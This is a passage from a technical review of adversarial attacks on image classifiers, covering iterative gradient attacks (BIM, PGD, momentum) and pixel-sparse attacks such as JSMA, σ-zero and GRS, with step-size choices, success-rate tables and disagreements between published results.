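*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case of this kind in classifiers for cybersecurity data. PGD, another iterative attack, had been weaker than FGSM on two datasets, which reviewers found counterintuitive. When the researchers varied the step size α, PGD was weakest at α = 0.01, grew stronger as α increased, and overtook FGSM from about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, so PGD cannot use all of a larger budget ε, whereas FGSM always does. The paper recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, separately for each ε. It describes the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same limit on total change applies to images.

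Setting α = ε/k only just meets the condition, so the attack has no spare steps to correct a mistake. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, because the pixel must also step back. In the two-pixel example, seven steps of 0.05 add up to the budget of 0.35, but the attack needs nine.

Kurakin and colleagues allowed for this on ImageNet by using steps of one grey level and setting the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

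| ε (0–255 scale) | 1.25ε | ε + 4 | Steps taken | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 32 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 128 | 160 | 132 | 132 | 4 |

The two formulas give the same number of steps at ε = 16. A pixel can take two wrong steps there and still reach the edge of the budget, and at ε = 128 it can still take only two, out of 132. Kurakin and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic that lets the attack reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At ε = 2 the formula gives 2.5 steps. Torchattacks, which applies the rule if the user sets the number of steps to zero, rounds this down to 2 and so leaves no spare step.

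### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM pushes the image away from its true class and accepts whatever wrong class comes next. On ImageNet this can produce dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried aiming at the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, which is usually very different from the true one. Write hₜ for the gradient at xₜ of the loss computed as if that least likely class were the right answer. The attack repeats

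xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(hₜ)).

The update has a minus sign because the attacker now wants to reduce this loss. The step size and number of steps are the same as for BIM.

The method is a targeted attack, but Kurakin and colleagues scored it by the network's accuracy, so any wrong answer counts as a success. For example, if the attack tries to make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane, the answer "cat" also counts. The success rates below are therefore untargeted, and the attack may have reached its chosen class less often.

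### Projection and random starts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as a search for the highest loss within the budget. They recommended projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for such problems:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)).

The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this is the same as BIM's clip. Under ℓ2, projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε, so with a budget of 2 it multiplies a perturbation of length 5 by 0.4. The ℓ2 step also follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

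In the ℓ∞ case, PGD differs from BIM mainly in its starting point. Mądry and colleagues chose each pixel's initial change uniformly at random between −ε and ε. This moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient can be unrepresentative, and lets the experimenter run the attack several times and keep the best result. Dong and colleagues left PGD out of their 2019 benchmark because it often performs much like BIM. Some recent papers use the name PGD for an attack that starts at the original image, so a paper that reports a PGD curve should specify where the runs began.

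A random start also requires more steps. A pixel that starts at −ε has to move 2ε to reach +ε, so the steps must add up to at least 2ε for the attack to be able to reach every point in the budget.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. A single run therefore usually finds a perturbation about as harmful as any PGD could find.

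Restarts can still raise the success rate, because a small difference in loss decides the outcome for an image close to the boundary between success and failure. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, one run of 40 steps at ε = 0.3 left an accuracy of 93.2%. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and using 20 restarts of 40 steps reduced it to 90.4%. Both changes together reduced it to 89.3%, which raised the success rate from 5.7% to 9.6%, given a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Longer runs may help partly because they can move pixels further. In 40 steps of 0.01, a pixel moves by at most 0.4, but the far edge of its allowed range can be 0.6 away.

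### Momentum

BIM forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. Dong and colleagues, in their momentum paper, instead kept a running total m of the gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁).

The running total of gradients starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1, the value they used, every past gradient counts equally. Gradient size varies a lot along the path, so they divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm to keep a few large ones from dominating the total. They set α to ε divided by the number of steps, which keeps the image within the budget without clipping.

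Momentum makes an attack's path steadier but slower to change direction. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. BIM raises the pixel once and then lowers it three times. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so the momentum attack raises the pixel three times before lowering it.

Dong and colleagues found that this steadiness made no visible difference when the attacker had the target model's gradients, as the success curves of the two attacks on Inception v3 coincided. Momentum helps the attack fool models other than the one it was built for.

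### What Kurakin and colleagues measured on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues also tested BIM and the least-likely-class method, with ε from 2 to 128, in the 50,000-image experiment where FGSM's curve stayed nearly flat up to ε = 32. BIM did better than FGSM at small and moderate ε but stopped improving at about ε = 48. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at quite small ε.

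The two iterative methods make finer changes than FGSM and don't always use the whole perturbation budget. This may explain why FGSM's success rate kept rising at the largest budgets while BIM's stopped rising. At those budgets, FGSM destroys the image, while BIM may change it far less than allowed and leave it recognisable.

Their later paper gives exact figures for a normally trained Inception v3 with a clean accuracy of 78.3%. The success rates below are percentages of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

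| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy, BIM | Success, BIM | Accuracy, least likely class | Success, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 60% | 23.3% | 70% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 64% | 5.5% | 93% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 66% | 1.8% | 98% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 67% | 0.7% | 99% |

BIM succeeds more often than FGSM, but its success rate rises almost as little with the perturbation budget. An eightfold increase in the budget raised BIM's success rate by seven percentage points, while FGSM's rose from 47% to 52% on a similar network over the same budgets. The least-likely-class method gained 29 points and left hardly any images correctly classified.

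This is odd, because BIM has the easier goal. Any misclassification caused by the least-likely-class method would also count as a success for BIM, so at ε = 16 adversarial examples existed within the budget for at least 99% of the images. BIM failed to find one for about a third of those images, even though the two methods used the same network, step size and number of steps and differed only in the loss.

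### The conflict over BIM's plateau

Dong and colleagues attacked the same architecture with BIM at the same budget of 16 and report a success rate of 100%.

| | Kurakin and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at ε = 16 | 20 of size 1 | 10 of size 1.6 |
| Images | ImageNet validation images, including those the network already got wrong | 1,000 validation images that all the tested models classified correctly |
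| Loss | cross-entropy with the true class | cross-entropy with the true class |
| BIM's success | about 67% | 100% |

The steps are unlikely to be the cause. Kurakin and colleagues took more steps, and their least-likely-class method did very well with the same steps. When Dong and colleagues repeated their attack with a step size of 1 at budgets from 1 to 40, BIM soon reached a 100% success rate again.

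The choice of images doesn't explain the gap either. Images that several networks all classify correctly are probably easier than average to recognise, so if anything they should be harder to attack. Images that the network misclassified before the attack lower the accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues report, which makes BIM look stronger in their results.

Kurakin and colleagues found the plateau in more than one trained network. On 1,000 random images at ε = 16, BIM error rates were 78% and 79% on two separately trained copies of Inception v3, and 73% on Inception v4. Dong and colleagues, however, report 99.9% success on Inception v4. The two groups' networks may still have been trained differently. Kurakin and colleagues used label smoothing by default, which teaches a network to give the true class slightly less than full probability. In their adversarially trained networks, switching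 off either label smoothing or dropout, another default, changed accuracy under attack by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The two groups used the same loss on paper, but their code for computing it may behave differently. The top-5 results hint at this. At ε = 16, BIM left the true class in first place on 25.9% of images and in the top five on 28.8%, so the true class was in places two to five on only about 3% of images. Under FGSM, on one of the separately trained copies, that share was about 19%. If BIM had merely run out of steps, the true class should have been in second or third place on many images.

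This pattern would fit a gradient that gives no useful direction on some images. The gradient of the true-class cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − 1 for the true class, where p is its predicted probability, and the predicted probability of the class for every other class. All these values are close to zero when the network is confident and right. If the program rounds them badly, BIM gets a wrong direction or none. The least-likely-class loss has a large gradient on the same images, because the network gives its target class a probability near zero. That would explain why the least-likely-class method worked and BIM didn't. However, label smoothing discourages extreme probabilities, which counts against this explanation, and neither group tested the explanation.

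The cause of the conflict is therefore not established, but other results suggest that Kurakin and colleagues' BIM figures are the unusual ones. In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, and FGSM reduced it to 21.6%. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that an undefended ResNet-50 misclassified ImageNet images after a median of only three steps at ε = 4/255. The plateau at two thirds therefore probably reflects one group's set-up rather than a limit on iterative attacks.

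### Step size and number of steps in 2025 and 2026

Recent work usually bases the step size on the budget. Doldo and colleagues used α = ε/4 with up to 1,000 steps, starting from the original image. They note that ε/4 is often a good choice, though not the best for every model. In the two-pixel example, the attack finds the adversarial example in six steps of ε/4, compared with nine steps of ε/7.

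Most of those 1,000 steps are unnecessary. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 defended models, and on the images where the attack succeeded, the median number of steps was two or three. On the remaining images, the attack often cycled. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current perturbation, so if the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same steps forever. A typical cycle alternates between two points on the edge of the perturbation budget, on either side of a better point that the step size is too coarse to hit. Stopping as soon as a perturbation recurred gave the same accuracy as the full run and saved up to 96% of the steps.

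Their results also show that the later steps of a long run add little to the success rate. On seven CIFAR models, raising the limit from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points. A few images need hundreds of steps, but too few to visibly change a success curve.

Researchers still disagree about whether a fixed step is good enough. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says a fixed step is suboptimal and doesn't guarantee convergence, and describes an alternative, Auto-PGD, which adds momentum and starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either fewer than about 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

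Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on the same seven CIFAR models. Auto-PGD was the stronger attack on two of them, by about half a point and just over a point. It was weaker on the other five, and on four of those it left accuracy between 7 and 11 points higher. Gaps that large are surprising because both methods maximize the same loss. Doldo and colleagues ran the existing Auto-PGD code without tuning it, so the code or its settings may be partly responsible. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that an adaptive step always gives the higher success-rate curve.

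Under ℓ2, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs 10 steps of PGD with two step sizes, α = ε/4 and α = ε/10, from five starting points each. It compares the ten results with a one-step perturbation and keeps the most harmful, so the combined attack is never weaker than the one-step attack. The two step sizes complement each other because ten steps of ε/10 can move only ε in total, which is not enough to cross the ε-ball from a random start, while ten steps of ε/4 can move 2.5ε.

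Plotting the average loss after each step is a simple way to check whether an attack runs for enough steps. If the loss is still climbing at the last step, the attack needs more. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss rose and then levelled off during 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, quickly on an undefended model and much more slowly on two adversarially trained ones. But a level loss at one budget is a poor guide to success at others. After the 20 steps at ε = 0.1, the average losses of the two adversarially trained models differed by only 0.052, but their accuracies under attack at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

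### Restarts and the choice of loss

Restarts raise the success rate a little at every perturbation size. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD attacks on image models with three random starts per image. Success rates rose, but the more vulnerable models generally remained more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* also found little change in order when it ranked 20 models by the results of 10-step PGD. The rankings with one start and with five had a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random start whenever it fell into a cycle, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on their seven CIFAR models.

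Running the attack from one starting point is usually enough to compare models, but several are worth the extra computation when the aim is to find the highest success rate at each perturbation budget. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds, so adding a restart cannot lower the success rate at any budget.

The choice of loss can matter more, at least on some models. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, shows that floating-point rounding distorts the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and makes models look more robust than they are. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the true class's logit leads the others by more than about 17, its probability p rounds to exactly 1. The true class's term in the gradient, p − 1, then becomes zero, while the terms for the other classes remain tiny but positive. The gradient therefore omits the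 effect of lowering the true class's logit, which should account for half of it. Taking the sign doesn't help, because that removes only the gradient's overall size, and the error is in its direction. If the lead is above about 100, the other terms can become zero too, and then the attack doesn't change the input at all.

Yu uses a loss with a scaling factor chosen to keep these rounding errors small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy and two common losses that compare logits directly, Carlini and Wagner's loss and the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Doldo and colleagues, however, found only marginal differences between cross-entropy and the DLR loss when they ran Auto-PGD on their CIFAR models. The two findings are compatible if rounding mainly weakens attacks on very confident models, but neither paper establishes how common such models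 are.

An experimenter can test this with little compute by running the first attack with cross-entropy, then using a loss based on logits to attack only the images on which the first attack failed. If many of these second attacks succeed, the cross-entropy loss caused part of the flat stretch in the first curve.

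## Running the saliency-map attack: size as the number of pixels changed

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels as much as possible, so its budget is measured in pixels rather than grey levels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it as a targeted attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attacker picks a wrong class t and brightens a few pixels at a time until the model classifies the image as t. The main difficulty is deciding which pixels to brighten.

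### The Jacobian and the saliency map

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one class score changes as one pixel gets brighter. For a network that classifies MNIST digits, it has 10 rows and 784 columns. FGSM uses only the gradient of the loss, which combines all the class scores, whereas JSMA uses the target class's derivatives separately from those of the other classes.

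Write Zⱼ for the logit of class j. For each pixel i, the attack computes two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect on the target class, and

bᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all the other classes.

The saliency map gives pixel i the score aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and 0 otherwise. The two sign conditions require that brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. A pixel with a = 2 and b = −3 scores 6, but one with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 0, because brightening it also raises the other classes' combined score. An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses both conditions.

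Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives from the logits because the softmax step that follows makes derivatives extreme. Using probabilities would also make the two sign conditions equivalent. Probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel sum to zero, and b would equal −a and the score would be a². With logits, the target's logit and those of the other classes can all rise together, so both conditions matter.

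### Why the attack picks pixels in pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search for the best pair. They sum a over the two pixels, do the same for b, and apply the conditions to these sums. In their example, the pair meets the conditions even though neither pixel does alone.

| | Effect on the target (a) | Effect on the other classes (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
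| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | rejected, because the other classes gain |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | rejected, because the target loses |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | accepted, with a score of 26.55 |

Changing the first pixel greatly raises the target class's score but also slightly raises the combined score of the other classes, and changing the second pixel offsets that slight rise. Groups of three or more pixels would qualify even more often, but the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size.

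### The loop and its two parameters

The parameter θ is the amount added to each chosen pixel, and Υ is the largest share of pixels the attack may change. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both pixels.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image.

The attack stops when the model classifies the image as the target class, the maximum number of rounds is reached, or no pixels are left to search. Each round changes two pixels, so a cap of 14.5% on a 784-pixel image allows 784 × 0.145 / 2 = 56.84 rounds, rounded down to 56. The attack can therefore change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

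With θ = +1, the usual setting, the attack turns each chosen pixel fully white, removes it from the search and never reverses the change. A pixel that helped in round 3 may be unnecessary by round 10, but it still counts towards the total, so the number of changed pixels is only an upper bound on how many the attacker needed.

The cap determines only when the attack stops, not which pixels it picks, so one run with a high cap gives the success rate at every smaller cap.

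A smaller θ spreads the change over more pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested this with a variant of JSMA on MNIST. With full changes, the attack altered 14.9 pixels on average, with a mean ℓ2 size of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, it altered 31.5 pixels, but the mean ℓ2 size fell to 1.71. Which setting gives the smaller perturbation depends on the norm, so a JSMA result should include θ as well as the cap.

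### The 2015 experiment on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and aimed each image at all nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With θ = +1 and a cap of 14.5% on the pixels changed, the attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 pixels. The success rate was nearly the same on all three sets, so it made little difference whether the network had seen the image in training.

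They chose the cap after measuring how the success rate varied with it, and found that larger caps raised the rate only slightly. Most of the 3% or so of attempts that failed would still have failed with a few more pixels changed.

Darkening pixels (θ = −1) worked much less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels on average, 3.62%, but that average excludes the third of attempts that failed. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink removes information the network needs to recognise any digit at all. A digit image is also mostly black background, so it has far fewer pixels to darken than to brighten.

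The attack sometimes makes an image look partly like the target digit. When Papernot and colleagues started from an all-black image, they could clearly recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. An attempt that changes enough pixels can therefore "succeed" by making the picture look more like another digit, so it matters what people see in the altered images.

### Which digits are hard, and what people see

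The success rate averaged 97% but varied widely between digits. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to get misclassified, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. The pairs of original and target digits with low success rates also needed the most changed pixels, as one would expect if more of their attempts reached the cap. The extra pixels for these pairs were needed to move the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target took about as many pixels as for any other pair.

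To compare pairs without depending on one cap, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack at nine caps from 0.3% to 38.3% and combined the results into a hardness score. For each step from one cap to the next, they multiplied the gain in success rate by the average distortion (the share of pixels changed) over that step, then added up the products. If success rises from 20% to 60% while the average distortion rises from 1% to 3%, the step contributes 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%. The comparison is fair only if every pair gets close to 100% success at the largest cap. If a pair reaches only 50%, the half of its images on which the attack failed add nothing to its score, so the pair looks easier to attack than it is.

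They also tested 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants named the right digit 95.3% of the time on unaltered digits, about 90% of the time on altered digits with less than 14.29% distortion, and 71% of the time above that level.

Papernot and colleagues treat 14.29% as the threshold below which people aren't fooled. But 14.29% is 112 pixels out of 784, the most that their cap of 14.5% allows, so it is probably one of the levels they happened to test and not a precisely located limit. Even below the threshold, people's accuracy drops by five points, so some of the attack's successes are on images that people also misread. A strict count would exclude those images.

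### Success rate against the pixel cap

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, ran JSMA on CIFAR-10 with five different caps on the percentage of values changed. They attacked a large network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small ℓ∞ changes, and a small network trained with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran an untargeted version of JSMA on photographs of traffic signs, against a substitute network trained to imitate another one. They used the same five percentages, but as the exact share of values to change, so the attack continued even after the network's answer had changed. Images in both studies have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and both groups count every colour value separately, so 1% is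 about 30 of 3,072 values.

| Share of values | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (targeted, cap) | CIFAR-10, weight decay (targeted, cap) | Traffic signs (untargeted, exact share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 20% | 65.9% |
| 2% | 58% | 52% | 81.2% |
| 3% | 81% | 69% | 88.5% |
| 4% | 86% | 81% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 89% | 88% | 96.0% |

All three curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. The adversarially trained network resisted small changes to every pixel, but this gave it little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

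The CIFAR-10 columns come from only ten source images each, or 90 attempts per cap. At a cap of 1%, the networks seem to differ by 13 percentage points. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the attack at that cap with 100 images, the success rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, so nearly the whole gap came from the choice of images. They also kept images that the networks misclassified before the attack. An attempt on such an image succeeds without any change if the network already gives it the target label, but this can happen for at most one of the image's nine targets, so it adds little to the success rate.

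### Why papers report different success rates for the same attack

Combey and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same type of network, the same cap and the same θ, but JSMA succeeded in only 87.3% of attempts on test images. They attribute the difference to their network being more accurate. When they trained a second, less accurate copy and attacked it on 1,000 images, JSMA's success rate was 96.7%, close to the 2015 figure.

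Two networks with nearly the same test accuracy can differ by ten points under the same attack. The 2015 network scored 99.41% on test images and Combey and colleagues' first network scored 99.49%, so test accuracy can't fully explain the difference. The networks differed more on their training images, where they scored 98.93% and 99.98%. Combey and colleagues' network, which resisted JSMA better, had fitted its training data almost perfectly. This may have made it more confident, though they didn't test this.

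Other papers change the attack itself. Wiyatno and Xu set no cap and reported, for each image, only the target that JSMA reached in the fewest rounds. This way the success rate on MNIST was 100%, so attacks can be compared only by the number of pixels they changed. JSMA changed 17.9 pixels on average when it used probabilities as class scores and 52.0 when it used logits.

| | Targets | Cap | Scores | Success | Mean pixels changed in successes |
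|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | all nine | 112 pixels | logits | 97.1% | 32 |
| Combey and colleagues, first network | all nine | 112 pixels | logits | 87.3% | 45 |
| Combey and colleagues, second network | all nine | 112 pixels | logits | 96.7% | not reported |
| Wiyatno and Xu | easiest | none | probabilities | 100% | 18 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | easiest | none | logits | 100% | 52 |

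The last row looks odd because the easiest target should need fewer pixels than the average one. The missing cap may be one reason. In the first three rows, images that needed 200 pixels would count as failures and drop out of the mean, but in the last row they stay in and raise it.

The result for logits also conflicts with Papernot and colleagues' finding that logits worked better than probabilities. This is probably because each choice has a weakness, and which weakness matters more depends on the network. Probabilities give useless derivatives when one class's probability is so close to 1 that they barely change, while logits lead the attack to select pixels partly for their effect on classes that had no chance of being predicted.

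*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) uses the name JSMA for yet another procedure, which changes one pixel per round for a fixed number of rounds, 80 on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. The paper plots accuracy against the size of the change, which it calls ε. This is the same quantity as θ, so the plot can't be directly compared with a curve whose axis is the number of pixels changed.

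### Variants that choose better pixels

Suppose the network gives class A a probability of 0.5, the target class 0.49, class C 0.01 and every other class 0. Only class A stands in the attacker's way, but JSMA gives the derivatives of all the other classes equal weight. Combey and colleagues multiply each class's derivative by its probability, so that class A dominates the sum. They justify this with the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability Fₜ:

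∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over the other classes k.

The weighted sum in their saliency map is the last term of this formula. The attack therefore keeps the steadier derivatives of the logits without wasting pixels on classes that have little chance of being predicted. A second variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − xᵢ, the amount it can still brighten, because a pixel that is already light grey can't change much, however large its derivative.

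| | MNIST success | MNIST mean changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

On both datasets, the attacks were tested only on images that the networks had classified correctly, with at most 56 rounds per attempt. JSMA fell 13 percentage points short of 100% success on MNIST. At least 11 of those points were due to its choice of pixels, since a better choice succeeded within the same limit.

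Wiyatno and Xu removed two other restrictions. Their untargeted version lowers the score of the true class and accepts any wrong class. Their "maximal" version considers every class and both brightening and darkening in every round, then changes the pixel pair that scores highest. On the network where targeted JSMA changed 17.9 pixels with probabilities, the maximal version changed 14.1. With logits, targeted JSMA changed 52.0 and the maximal version 15.3, so the freedom to switch targets avoids most of the extra changes that come with logits.

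### Why the pair search fails on large images

In every round, JSMA searches all pairs of values in the image, and an image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. MNIST images have about 307,000 pairs and CIFAR-10 images about 4.7 million, if each colour value counts separately. Inception v3 takes ImageNet photographs with 299 × 299 pixels and three colours, which gives 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs. Storing one 32-bit score for each pair would take about 144 gigabytes. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. Searching single pixels takes much less compute, but they found that it dramatically lowers the success rate.

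The attack can find the best pair without checking every pair. A pixel can't be in the best pair if two other pixels each raise the target's score more and lower the other classes' scores more, because replacing it with whichever of the two isn't already in the pair would improve both sums. Discarding all such pixels usually leaves a short list to pair up. The other large computation, the full 1,000-row Jacobian, is also avoidable, because the attack needs only the gradient of the target's logit and the gradient of the sum of the other logits.

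A faster search would still rely on derivatives to predict the effect of a very large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such predictions during a search by comparing the predicted effect of changing one more pixel with the true effect, measured by making the change and running the network. On nine defended CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was close to useless. On two of those ImageNet models, changing the pixels predicted to help most left the attacker slightly worse off on average.

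The paper explains this by bounding the prediction's error at λC/2 when a pixel moves across its whole range, where C is the number of colours and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes along the way. Smaller steps would reduce the error, but an attack that turns pixels fully on or off doesn't take them.

### How later attacks choose their pixels

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack shrinks the set of changed pixels, whereas JSMA grows it. It first runs their ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then finds the pixel whose change contributed least, restores it permanently, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels that worked. The attack therefore chooses each pixel to restore using a perturbation that already fools the model. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Combey and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.89%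 with 25 changed values on average, but the attack took about an hour and a half to generate nine adversarial examples for one image, compared with 100 seconds for their own variants.

Other attacks adapt gradient descent to a limit on the number of pixels changed. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the k largest changes. *SegPAR* (2026) describes it as prone to local optima, where no small step leads to a better set of pixels. Sparse-PGD (sPGD) stores how much each pixel would change separately from a score for whether it changes at all, and the k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. The attack improves both the changes and the scores by gradient steps, and redraws the mask when progress stalls.

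Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count itself. The number of changed values jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves, so it has no useful gradient. They use the sum of

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001,

which is smooth. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the attack can lower the total by shrinking small changes. This alone leaves many tiny changes behind, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar smooth count to limit single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

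σ-zero runs easily on ImageNet. Against an undefended ResNet-18, it succeeded on 82.6% of 1,000 images with at most 24 changed values out of 150,528, and on 95.9% with at most 50. These rates include images that the model got wrong without any change. With no cap, the success rate was 100%.

Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. It keeps a set of k changed pixels, randomly swaps some of them for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and accepts the result only if the loss improves. This is slow when the gradient would have identified good pixels, but misleading gradients don't affect it.

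*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS also swaps pixels in and out of a set of k, but it draws the candidates with probabilities based on the gradient. These probabilities depend only weakly on the gradient when adding pixels and more strongly when dropping them, because the measurements showed that the gradient is a much better guide for pixels already in the set. The sign of the gradient determines whether each colour of a new pixel is set to 0 or 1. The attack then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

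JSMA has neither safeguard, since it accepts every change it chooses from the derivatives and can't later remove a pixel from the set it has changed. A version of GRS that accepted every swap had a failure rate 9 to 29 percentage points higher than the original.

The table shows the accuracy of standard, undefended models under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. One pixel includes all three colour channels.

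| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 36.8% | 42.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 6.2% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| sPGD (better of two versions) | 8.7% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| GRS | 6.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |

GreedyPixel is the attack in the table most similar to JSMA. It ranks the pixels once, by their gradients on the original image, and changes them one at a time in that order. At a budget of five pixels, the model appears ten times as robust under GreedyPixel as under GRS.

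σ-zero's place in the table seems to contradict Cinà and colleagues, who found that it beat PGD₀, sPGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. But they counted single colour values and gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps, while the 2026 comparison counts whole pixels and allows 10,000. σ-zero also looks for the smallest change it can find, whereas the others put all their effort into succeeding within a fixed k. A budget of 24 values could be 8 whole pixels or parts of 24, so results in the two units don't convert into each other.

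Even the strongest single attack misses some images that other attacks break. Researchers usually measure ℓ0 robustness with an ensemble of Sparse-RS and two versions of sPGD, which counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. GRS came within one percentage point of this ensemble, or beat it, in 17 of 18 main tests. With five pixels changed, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 5.7% under the ensemble, 6.0% under GRS, and 5.0% when an image counted as broken if either the ensemble or GRS succeeded.

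## Comparing the three attacks on the same images

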